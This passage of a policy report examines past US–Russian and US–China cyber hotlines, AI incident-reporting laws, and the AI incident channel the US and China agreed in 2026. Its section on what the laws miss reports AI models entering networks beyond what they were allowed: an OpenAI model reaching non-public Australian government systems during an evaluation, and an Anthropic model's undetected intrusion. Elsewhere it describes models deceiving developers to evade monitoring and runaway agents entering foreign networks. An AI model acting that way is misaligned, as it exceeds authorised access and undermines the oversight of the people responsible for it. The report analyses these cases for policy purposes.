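Nikolai Murashov, the Russian official who offered to publish the correspondence, was deputy director of the national computer incident centre, which he said had analysed the American data and written the answer. The centre belongs to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, which the United States had sanctioned in December 2016 over the election interference. The Russian end of the nuclear link is in the Ministry of Defence, which also includes the GRU, the military intelligence service. In 2018 the United States charged twelve GRU officers with the election hacking.

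The Americans therefore had to assume that colleagues of the suspected hackers would read any technical detail they sent. They had good reason to keep the first message general to avoid helping Russian intelligence, but this probably made it less convincing, and Moscow could dismiss it as vague.

A criminal case in March 2017 made such fears look reasonable. The Justice Department charged two FSB officers with directing and paying criminals who stole data on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. The officers worked in the FSB unit that was the FBI's point of contact in Moscow for cybercrime. One of the alleged hackers was already on the FBI's list of most wanted cyber criminals, and prosecutors said the officers gave him information to help him avoid detection. If the charges were right, an American request for help with this man would have gone to the unit that was employing him. Moscow denied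 that the FSB was involved.

Russia was similarly suspicious of its own officials. In February 2019 a Moscow court sentenced Sergei Mikhailov, a former senior officer of that unit, to 22 years in prison for treason. The trial was secret, but Russian media reported that he had passed material from a cybercrime investigation to the FBI. After that, any officer who had to answer an American message would have had a personal reason to write as little as possible.

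In the United States, the same suspicion made cooperation politically difficult. After meeting Putin in Hamburg in July 2017, President Trump wrote that they had discussed "an impenetrable Cyber Security unit" to guard against election hacking. Members of Congress objected to working on this with the government they blamed for the hacking, and Trump dropped the idea almost at once.

### From Geneva to the REvil arrests

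The next attempt dealt with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In May 2021 an attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American East Coast. US officials traced it to criminals in Russia, and the two governments began informal talks before Putin met President Joe Biden in Geneva in June.

In Geneva, Biden asked Putin to act against the criminals and gave him a list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that should be off limits to attack. Putin said that Russia had answered every American request about cyber incidents in depth and that the Americans had ignored every Russian one. No public data exists to check this claim, but if a channel mostly serves one side's requests, the other side has little reason to keep it.

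The presidents set up an expert group under Khramov and Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber issues. By September 2021, according to PIR Center, the two countries had resumed cooperation under a 1999 treaty on legal assistance in criminal cases, which they had barely used for years. The United States began sending Russian investigators evidence about several criminal groups. The emergency teams also started using their link again. In October the two governments, normally rivals on cyber questions at the UN, proposed a joint resolution there.

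On 14 January 2022 the FSB arrested suspected members of REvil, a ransomware group that had attacked the meat producer JBS and the software company Kaseya. That afternoon an unnamed American official credited the expert group, through which the United States had shared information about individuals in Russia. The official also said that one of those arrested was responsible for the Colonial attack (White House, *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity*, 2022).

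This is the clearest documented success of a US–Russian cyber channel. The Americans asked about criminals, so Russia could act without admitting to anything its own services had done. But the arrests came while Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine, and reporters on the same call asked who had just hacked Ukrainian government websites. The official said Washington saw no connection between the arrests and Ukraine, but would not comment on the Kremlin's motives. According to SC World's *Russia nixes US charges against REvil defendants as cooperation fizzles*, many observers thought Moscow was doing the minimum to avoid sanctions, or hoping that Washington would tolerate an attack on Ukraine to preserve cooperation on ransomware.

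### How the talks ended

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In April, Khramov said the White House had notified Moscow that it was leaving the talks and closing the channel. According to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*, he added that by then the two sides had exchanged lists of their critical infrastructure and Russia had followed with proposals for protecting it jointly. An adversary could also use such a list to choose targets, although the sectors on Biden's list were already public.

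A deputy foreign minister, Oleg Syromolotov, later told TASS that Washington had ended the dialogue in March "without providing any explanations". The only American account comes from a National Security Council spokesperson, who said in April that the group had not met "since Russia's brutal war on Ukraine", according to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a ‘dead end,’ Russian media reports*. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied a formal notice. Both accounts are consistent with the Americans having stopped because of the war rather than a problem within the group.

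The prosecutions suffered, and by May Russian investigators could charge the REvil suspects only with card fraud against two Mexicans living in the United States. Officials in Moscow blamed the lack of American evidence. Oleg Shakirov, a Moscow specialist in cyber policy, acknowledged that this might look like an excuse, but he was not surprised that investigators needed more from abroad, since the group had not attacked Russian organisations. Russian courts later sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years, as SecurityWeek reports. Four more received five-year sentences in 2025 but were released because they had already served the time (CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*).

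It is unclear how much the United States gave up by leaving the talks. Michael Daniel, who had led the American side of the 2013 working group, told SC World that he had expected little Russian help against cybercrime since the invasion of Crimea in 2014. He thought the criminals were useful to Moscow because they annoyed Western countries and gave cover to state attacks disguised as ransomware. If he is right, the arrests were a gesture, and Russia would probably have stopped making such gestures anyway. The talks lasted only eight months, which is too short to test this.

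In December 2025 Khramov said that cooperation could still resume under the 1999 treaty if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025).

### Calls that Beijing did not answer

China's best-known closure of a cyber channel came on 19 May 2014, the day the United States announced its charges against the five PLA officers. China's Foreign Ministry suspended the cyber working group that the two governments had set up the year before, saying that the United States lacked sincerity about solving such problems through dialogue. Nothing replaced it at that level until the agreement of September 2015.

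The group was the obvious place to discuss the hacking charges, and China suspended it because, in its view, the United States had gone to court instead of discussing them there. The suspension did the United States little harm, since it had mainly used the group to complain, and the charges remained in place.

Crisis calls have fared no better. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, list four cases:

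- In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. Calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing went unanswered.
- In 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. Again nobody answered.
- In 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China cancelled several military dialogues and left the Defense Telephone Link, the line between the two defence ministries, dormant.
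- In 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. China left the defence line dormant again.

China did not formally suspend the defence line in 2022 or 2023, but leaving calls unanswered had the same effect. After the balloon incident, its defence ministry confirmed that it had declined a call from the US defense secretary, saying that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for one. That was a refusal on principle, but no comparable explanation is on record for the silence in 1999 and 2001.

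In most of these cases, American and Chinese, the government that withdrew saw itself as the injured party. The United States froze the working group with Russia in 2014 and left the expert group in 2022 over Russia's actions in Ukraine. China had lost citizens in Belgrade and a pilot near Hainan. This is a serious weakness in any crisis channel, because an incident grave enough to need the channel is likely to leave one side feeling wronged. Refusing to talk is also an attractive punishment because it is visible, easy to reverse, and does little harm as long as nothing else goes wrong.

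### Who picks up the telephone

Some silence may come from how a government works rather than from a wish to punish. An officer on night duty can take down a message, but he cannot say whether his government ordered an operation, and he may fear for his career if he guesses. According to Carla Freeman, nobody in the Chinese system talks to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which would explain the unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 just as well as anger would. Karson and Koh report that setting up a call on the defence line takes 48 hours' notice.

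The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers avoid part of this problem because their duty officers only pass on messages in a fixed format, and other officials write the answers. This makes delivery reliable but does not speed up the answer. In 2016 the Russian reply depended on the FSB, regardless of what the duty officers at the Ministry of Defence thought of the question.

If governments moved the office that answers incident messages out of the intelligence services, those services would probably still see the evidence other countries send. The officials who know most about intrusions often work there, and a foreign ministry that receives a server log will probably forward it to them. The move could make the exchange look better, though, and so make the other side less afraid to send evidence.

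Choosing how senior a channel should be involves a similar trade-off. The 2021 expert group answered to the two presidents' staffs and produced arrests within seven months, but it ended within weeks once the presidents' relations collapsed. An exchange between technicians attracts less attention, and suspending it is less effective as a punishment, but technicians could not have ordered the FSB to arrest anyone.

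### Nuclear notices after 2022

The standard view is that channels stay open during political disputes when the exchanges are routine and technical and both sides find them useful. Karson and Koh make a similar case for a narrow channel, housed in civilian agencies, that officials use regularly outside emergencies. They think military institutions are especially exposed to political shocks, though they grant that no channel between the United States and China is immune.

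However, political distrust can disrupt even routine technical work. FIRST suspended Russian response teams in 2022, although such work was all they did. The notices that the United States and Russia exchange about nuclear weapons are a better test of whether routine exchanges survive distrust, because they have existed for decades and the war in Ukraine put them under great strain.

In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons. The two countries had exchanged data on their forces every six months under the treaty, along with frequent notices about movements and tests. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia stopped providing this information and that the United States withheld its own data in return. American officials told Time that the total number of notices from Russia would probably fall below 10% of its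 2019 level.

But Russia said it would continue to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles under a separate 1988 agreement. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov would not say whether this covered every test that New START had covered, according to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023).

Russia and the United States have continued to exchange launch notices since New START expired in early 2026, although talks on a replacement had not begun by late September (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026)). In June, Ryabkov said that Russia would keep the arrangements on missile launches and large strategic exercises, and that the hotlines still worked, according to Life.ru's *Горячие линии работают* (2026). In August, Russia's Foreign Ministry dismissed an appeal by the United States and 40 other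 states for at least 24 hours' notice of launches, but said that Russia already gives the Americans such notices on a reciprocal basis, as RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reports.

Most of this evidence comes from Russian officials, who like to present their country as the responsible party. It is still fairly credible because American satellites detect missile launches. If Russia had stopped announcing them, the United States would know and would have good reason to complain.

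The result supports only part of the standard answer. The New START notices were as routine and technical as the launch notices, yet Russia stopped sending them. They helped the Americans check Russia's forces. Russian launch notices also do this to a small extent, but they mainly protect Russia, which would suffer the retaliation if the Americans mistook a test for an attack. A launch notice also reveals little, because American satellites would detect the missile anyway, and the Americans can use those satellites to check that the notice was true.

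The sender also has first-hand knowledge. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that these centres carry information from the authority that took the action. The Russian military, for example, knows when it will launch a missile. But a government that hears about malicious traffic coming from its territory may first have to find out what happened from a company or its own spies.

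Few cyber notices share these advantages. A victim that reports an intrusion gains only if the other side chooses to help. A government whose own cyber tool has escaped can hope that nobody will trace it, whereas no government could expect a ballistic missile to go untraced.

The link between the centres can still carry a cyber inquiry within minutes, because it is staffed to handle nuclear notices. Neither government has publicly reported sending a cyber inquiry since the exchange over the 2016 election.

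## AI incident reporting and the US–China channel agreed in 2026

An AI incident, unlike a missile launch, will usually begin outside the government, because companies train most of the leading models in both the United States and China. In the first hours, perhaps only a company's engineers will know that its model has entered someone else's network or that a thief has copied the model's weights. Washington can't warn Beijing until the company has told an official who knows what to do with the news. The usefulness of the AI incident channel therefore depends partly on what companies have to report to their own governments.

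### What companies have to report

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, grave harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone the underlying rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

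The second duty, which has applied since August 2025, covers developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". A code of practice from July 2025 sets specific deadlines for developers that sign it: two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. Signing is voluntary, and the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included no Chinese developers.

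California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, who must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event;
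- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but its reporting deadline is much shorter. Large developers will have 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

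China has the shortest deadlines, but they apply to cyber incidents in general. Under rules in force since November 2025, an ordinary network operator has four hours to report a "relatively major" incident to the provincial cyberspace office. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to tell its supervising department and the police. An incident can count as relatively major if it causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or exposes the personal data of more than a million people. AI also appears in the national emergency-response plan revised in early 2025, and a standards committee issued guidance that year on how providers of generative AI services should grade and handle incidents. Both are meant to prepare officials and companies for an AI emergency, but neither gives developers a reporting deadline comparable to the one for cyber incidents.

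| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Route to another state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Serious harm, infrastructure disruption or breach of rights | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Yes, to regulators with a confidentiality arrangement |
| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | Serious incident, including theft of weights | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | The same |
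| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services | Only through Washington |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Close to California's | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Only through Washington |
| China's cyber incident rules | Cyber incident above a damage threshold | 1 to 4 hours | Cyberspace offices, supervising departments, police | None set out; the central government could decide to share |

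Only the EU's rules expressly provide for sharing information with other countries. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an arrangement with those regulators guarantees its protection. There is no public sign of such an arrangement with China.

In the American case, a warning to Beijing would need an extra step, because a report made under SB 53 goes first to California's emergency office. The law allows the office to share reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not require it to. An official in Sacramento could receive a report about a runaway model, decide that it needed more study, and not tell the federal officials who deal with China. A company can also contact the federal government directly, and in a grave case it probably would.

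### Incidents that the laws miss

The American laws mostly require reports only after somebody has been hurt, but an early warning is most valuable before then. If thieves copied a model's weights in California and had not yet used them, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. Under the EU's code, the same company would have five days to report it to the AI Office. European officials could then learn of the theft of an American model before the US government did.

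An incident at OpenAI crossed a border without obvious injury. According to EconoTimes, the company said that one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed records tied to individual patients or clients. On that description nobody died or was injured, so California's law would require a report only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. Yet if the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have found an American program in a government system and wanted to know at once who had sent it.

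The deadlines also start only when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic did not discover its model's January 2026 intrusion until August, so even a one-hour deadline would have produced a report seven months after the intrusion. A Californian developer that knows of an incident can still wait two weeks to report it and comply, and by then the victim's government may have reached its own conclusions about what happened.

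Incident reporting rules also leave a gap for armed forces and intelligence services. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the two American state laws are aimed at companies. If a military laboratory lost control of a model, the government would know first-hand, unlike in the commercial cases, but no outside body would expect a report from it.

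### What developers share voluntarily

Companies often tell each other about problems before any law requires them to tell a government. The main group for this among American AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about model flaws, threats from people trying to misuse models, and concerning capabilities.

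The forum distinguishes this sharing, in which companies warn each other, often before anything has gone wrong, from two other activities. Incident reporting means a developer telling an authority about a particular event, and incident response means containing it. This separation is useful in practice because a company's lawyers would probably let its engineers say much less to competitors if every message might count as a report to a regulator.

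It also means that a warning can reach every large American laboratory without reaching the US government, let alone China's. No Chinese company belonged to the forum when it announced the agreement. In April 2026, Bloomberg News reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share information about Chinese competitors that trained their models on the outputs of American models. Chinese developers are unlikely to see a group used this way as a neutral place to report their failures.

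Reports from different countries are also hard to compare, a problem that the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has worked on. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. They include what happened, who was harmed, how badly, and what the system was doing. The OECD also distinguishes an AI incident, in which harm has occurred, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. By that definition, a model that broke out of a test and did no damage would be a hazard. China is not an OECD member, but Chinese and American officials could still use the form. Using it would not oblige anyone to send a report, and a form with 29 criteria is better suited to a later review than to an urgent alert.

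The AI Incident Database is public and has collected cases since 2020. Members of the public submit reports, mostly from the news, and editors decide which ones describe an incident and group those about the same event. Researchers use its more than a thousand cases to see what kinds of failure recur. Because the database relies mostly on published accounts, the other government could already have read about a case in the news before it appears there, and the database is of little help with an incident that a company or government has not disclosed.

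### From Beijing to New York

Under President Biden, American and Chinese officials met once to discuss the risks of AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the Geneva talks nor the November agreement created a channel for sharing information about AI incidents.

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Stanford University's DigiChina project asked specialists about the results in a forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, which describes the promise of the newly announced channels as uncertain. In July, Reuters reported that the AI talks would take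 place before Xi's visit to Washington in late September.

The talks took place on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He wanted more openness between what he called "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", and he presented the idea as a means of communication rather than a treaty.

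Bessent's threshold is the only one that either government has publicly proposed. The sender would have to judge whether its own accident was a national security event, and for whom. If a model enters the systems of a foreign statistics office, the incident may be a nuisance to the company that runs the model but a security matter to the other country.

The Americans kept their export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of the talks, although Beijing wanted to reopen these more than any other issue. Stanciuc cites an earlier report by the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* that Washington also intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Bessent called the meeting successful (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Li called the talks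 "not bad". The official Chinese summary mentioned AI-related issues but not the American proposal.

The day after the meeting, the US president had yet to decide whether to approve a "hotline", sources told Fox Business (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026, *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*). He had approved it by the end of the week.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry confirmed the dialogue on 24 September. The ministry placed it under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". CCTV News' account of the same briefing names He and Bessent as the lead officials, so the dialogue is run by the people who negotiate tariffs. They have direct access to their presidents and meet often, which helps to get an agreement signed. But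 neither He's office nor the US Treasury runs AI models or investigates intrusions, and the trade truce they oversee is temporary. It was due to expire on 10 November, and the leaders extended it by two months.

### Two versions of the agreement

The White House released its account late on Friday, 25 September, in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs followed on Saturday with *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the key sentences of both texts, which differ by only a few words.

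| Subject | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

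The most visible difference between the American and Chinese wording is the name for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Since Trump uses the new term for AI in general, the two names probably refer to the same technology. But "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could cite the American wording.

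The difference in dates is smaller. A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese, and one in December would fit neither.

The governments agreed to "establish" a channel, so it did not yet exist. Neither text defines an incident or obliges either side to send a notice. In this respect the 2026 agreement is weaker than the 2015 cyber agreement, which at least included a promise to answer requests in good time. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what the two sides would tell each other.

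According to the Chinese text, the two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This agreement is separate from the AI item. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the Chinese statement light on details. An officer might not know which of the two lines to use if a military AI system caused an incident. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

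The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, set a limit on the American commitment. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

### What the Chinese side wanted to settle next

Some of the vagueness came from haste. In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person on the Chinese side of the negotiations, who said that time had been very short, so the two countries planned to take up the specifics in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* then sets out what those specifics might be.

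The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how soon, and what information to share. The article also argues that a government that fails to report should face consequences, and that the mechanism must not remain a verbal promise. Without reports, it argues, there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop.

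The article's scheme is more demanding than the line of communication Bessent described in New York, and closer to a set of binding rules. The article also calls for more countries to be heard, a direction Kratsios had warned against. It is not an official statement of China's position, but state media would be unlikely to publish such a list if Beijing found it embarrassing.

The article also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought that cooperation at the federal level might be slow and that California could try things out first. California has a reporting law that the federal government could learn from, but the state can't commit the US government to tell China anything.

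### Bessent's November remarks

Bessent spoke about the subject again on 10 November at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them. China's public summary of the September agreement includes neither topic.

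He said the two governments were building the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also said that, on Trump's instructions, officials had begun work on a new round of AI dialogue, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a date for the November exchange, although his remarks could be read to mean that it was already under way.

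Under the September proposal in New York, the test was whether an incident was a national security event. Bessent's November remarks shifted the emphasis to serious incidents involving a government's own "SI models". That wording fits a government giving notice of an incident involving its own model, but it leaves open whether a victim could use the channel to ask about a suspected attack by the other country's model. It is also unclear whether a Chinese model that anyone can download would count as China's own when a criminal in a third country runs it.

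### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. The mood was warm, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It doesn't mention the incident channel or the dialogue due that month. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, and that plan could later include the channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi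 Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the gathering the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If both governments confirm it, this goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, which concerned only nuclear weapons. As with the September texts, the American description is more definite than the Chinese one. Xinhua's account contains a general sentence about human control and nothing specific about military decisions.

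### Whether the November exchange took place

By 5 December neither government had publicly reported that the exchange planned for November had taken place, and no agreed document had appeared. The latest reference to the exchange is in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a Chinese commentary of 24 November. The news organisation Caixin published it with a photo caption that still described the next dialogue as set for that month.

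The officials may have met without announcing it, or the meeting may have been delayed until December. The governments may also regard the conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since AI came up there and Bessent had travelled with the president. That would fit the wording of both September texts, but probably not the plan that Yuyuan Tantian described, in which negotiators were to work through definitions and deadlines. Two presidents with Taiwan and tariffs on their agenda are unlikely to have done that.

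A delay of a few weeks would not mean much, since the hotline agreed in September 2015 took more than a year to open. It matters more for now that anyone with a serious AI incident to report in December 2026 would find no published procedure for the channel.

The following points were still unpublished:

- **The threshold.** Bessent has spoken of national security events and of serious incidents, but the governments have not published a shared definition. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that without one, either side could mistake a technical event for an attack.
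- **The staffing.** He and Bessent lead the dialogue. It is unknown which office in each country would receive a notice, whether anyone would be on duty at night, and whether that person could reach the company whose model was involved.
- **The deadline.** Bessent's word is "prompt". Nobody has said whether that means hours or days, or whether the time runs from the incident or from its discovery.
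- **The duty to reply.** Neither September text requires the recipient to answer, or even to confirm that a notice has arrived.

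## What the cyber record predicts for a notice about an AI incident

The channel so far has no published threshold for sending a notice and no duty to reply, so an official who learns of a serious incident will have to decide whether to tell the other government. The official will have to weigh largely the same drawbacks that have discouraged governments from sending cyber notices.

### The sender's choice

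A rough inequality puts the benefit and the costs side by side. A government sends a notice if

p × L > A + V + D

L is a loss the sender itself would suffer, such as retaliation by a government that mistook an accident for an attack, and p is the chance that the notice averts it. A is the harm to the sender from admitting blame, V is the harm from revealing a weakness, and D is the damage if a rival exploits the notice politically, for example by quoting it in trade talks. This is only an illustration. Nobody can measure these quantities well, and harm to people in the other country counts only if it also hurts the sender in some way.

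The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units. Each incident appears with a full account and with a narrower notice.

| Incident | Content | p × L | A + V + D | Send? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model | Full | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 10 + 40 + 20 = 70 | No |
| Stolen model | Narrow | 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 | 8 + 10 + 15 = 33 | Yes |
| Runaway agent | Full | 0.10 × 2,000 = 200 | 60 + 20 + 50 = 130 | Yes |
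| Runaway agent | Narrow | 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 | 50 + 5 + 40 = 95 | Barely |
| Near miss | Full | 0.02 × 200 = 4 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | No |
| Near miss | Narrow | 0.02 × 200 = 4 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | Not quite |

Suppose first that thieves have copied an American company's model and could use it against hospitals in both countries. A full account would describe what the model can do and how the thieves got in, and Chinese intelligence would learn from it that there is a copy worth finding. A narrower notice would give only the signs a network operator could use to recognise the stolen model at work. The narrower notice removes most of V with little loss of benefit, so the answer changes from no to yes.

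In the runaway-agent case, a model in training has entered the network of a Chinese power company. Narrowing the notice makes it less worthwhile to send here, reducing the sender's margin from 70 units to 5. A list of addresses helps the company clean its machines but doesn't explain how the agent got there. That explanation might calm the government, so a notice meant to reassure has to include some of it, even though it is embarrassing.

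In the near miss, an agent tried to break into a Chinese system and failed. For the Americans, the harm from reporting this in full far outweighs the benefit. Even an anonymous entry in a quarterly list does them slightly more harm than good, unless the Chinese send a list of their own in return. A Chinese list worth 2 units to the Americans would be enough for them to send theirs. This is a reason to exchange such reports routinely, though it holds only as long as both sides keep sending them.

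A government should weigh the drawbacks of sending a notice against those of staying silent. If the other government is likely to find out anyway, the sender will get most of the blame whether or not it writes, and more if it seems to have hidden something. This helps explain why Russia still announces missile launches that American satellites would detect.

### Five predictions

The inequality and the history of the cyber channels together suggest how the AI incident channel will develop. These predictions could turn out to be wrong:

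| Prediction | Basis in the cyber record | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments name contacts by mid-2027, before they agree on much else | Nearly all OSCE states named a contact; the 2015 hotline had working email addresses within nine months | No named offices by then, or a published definition of an incident first |
| In the first two years, test messages outnumber notices of serious incidents | OSCE contacts get two checks a year, and only three real uses of their network are well known | A published count with more notices than tests |
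| Governments rarely report near misses | No public example of an OSCE state reporting an incident that began with its own agencies or companies | Either government confirms several notices about events that harmed nobody |
| Allies hear first | Washington briefed London on the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, with no public sign that it briefed Beijing | Beijing learns of an American incident no later than London does |
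| The channel goes quiet after a political shock | China suspended talks or left calls unanswered in 1999, 2001, 2014, 2022 and 2023 | A planned test or meeting goes ahead within a month of, say, a crisis over Taiwan |

The first prediction is the most likely to hold, and so the least informative. Ten weeks after the September agreement, neither government had published the name of an office, but that delay is not unusually long by the standard of 2015.

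The second prediction covers only incidents serious enough to worry a government. The email line of 2016 reportedly carried heavy traffic, mostly about botnets and fake websites. If American and Chinese officials use the AI channel for similar routine traffic, such as lists of accounts that criminals have misused, those messages will soon outnumber the tests.

Confidential reports of near misses are the hardest to check, because a government that made one would have no reason to disclose it. AI companies now publish many of their own models' failures, which gives journalists one way to check. When one of these failures involves a Chinese system, journalists can ask whether Beijing already knew.

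The prediction that a government will tell its allies first applies best to thefts, jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, where many countries have an equal interest in the warning. It doesn't apply as well when the victim is not an ally. If an American AI agent is loose in a Chinese network, for example, telling Britain before China would do little good.

The prediction that a channel will go silent after a political shock has the most cases supporting it, but there is also some good evidence against it. OSCE contacts kept meeting after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Washington and Moscow still exchange launch notices. If a channel between Washington and Beijing survived a Taiwan crisis, that would suggest both governments had come to believe that AI notices protect them, as launch notices do.

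All five rest on a small number of cases, several of them involving the same two governments.

### Where the cyber comparison breaks down

Most cyber notices come from the victim, but the notice Bessent described would come from the source of the incident. A source is less willing to share because it has to admit fault, but its notice is more useful because it knows the cause. The cyber record contains almost no notices from a source to a rival, so it is a poor guide to how such a notice would fare.

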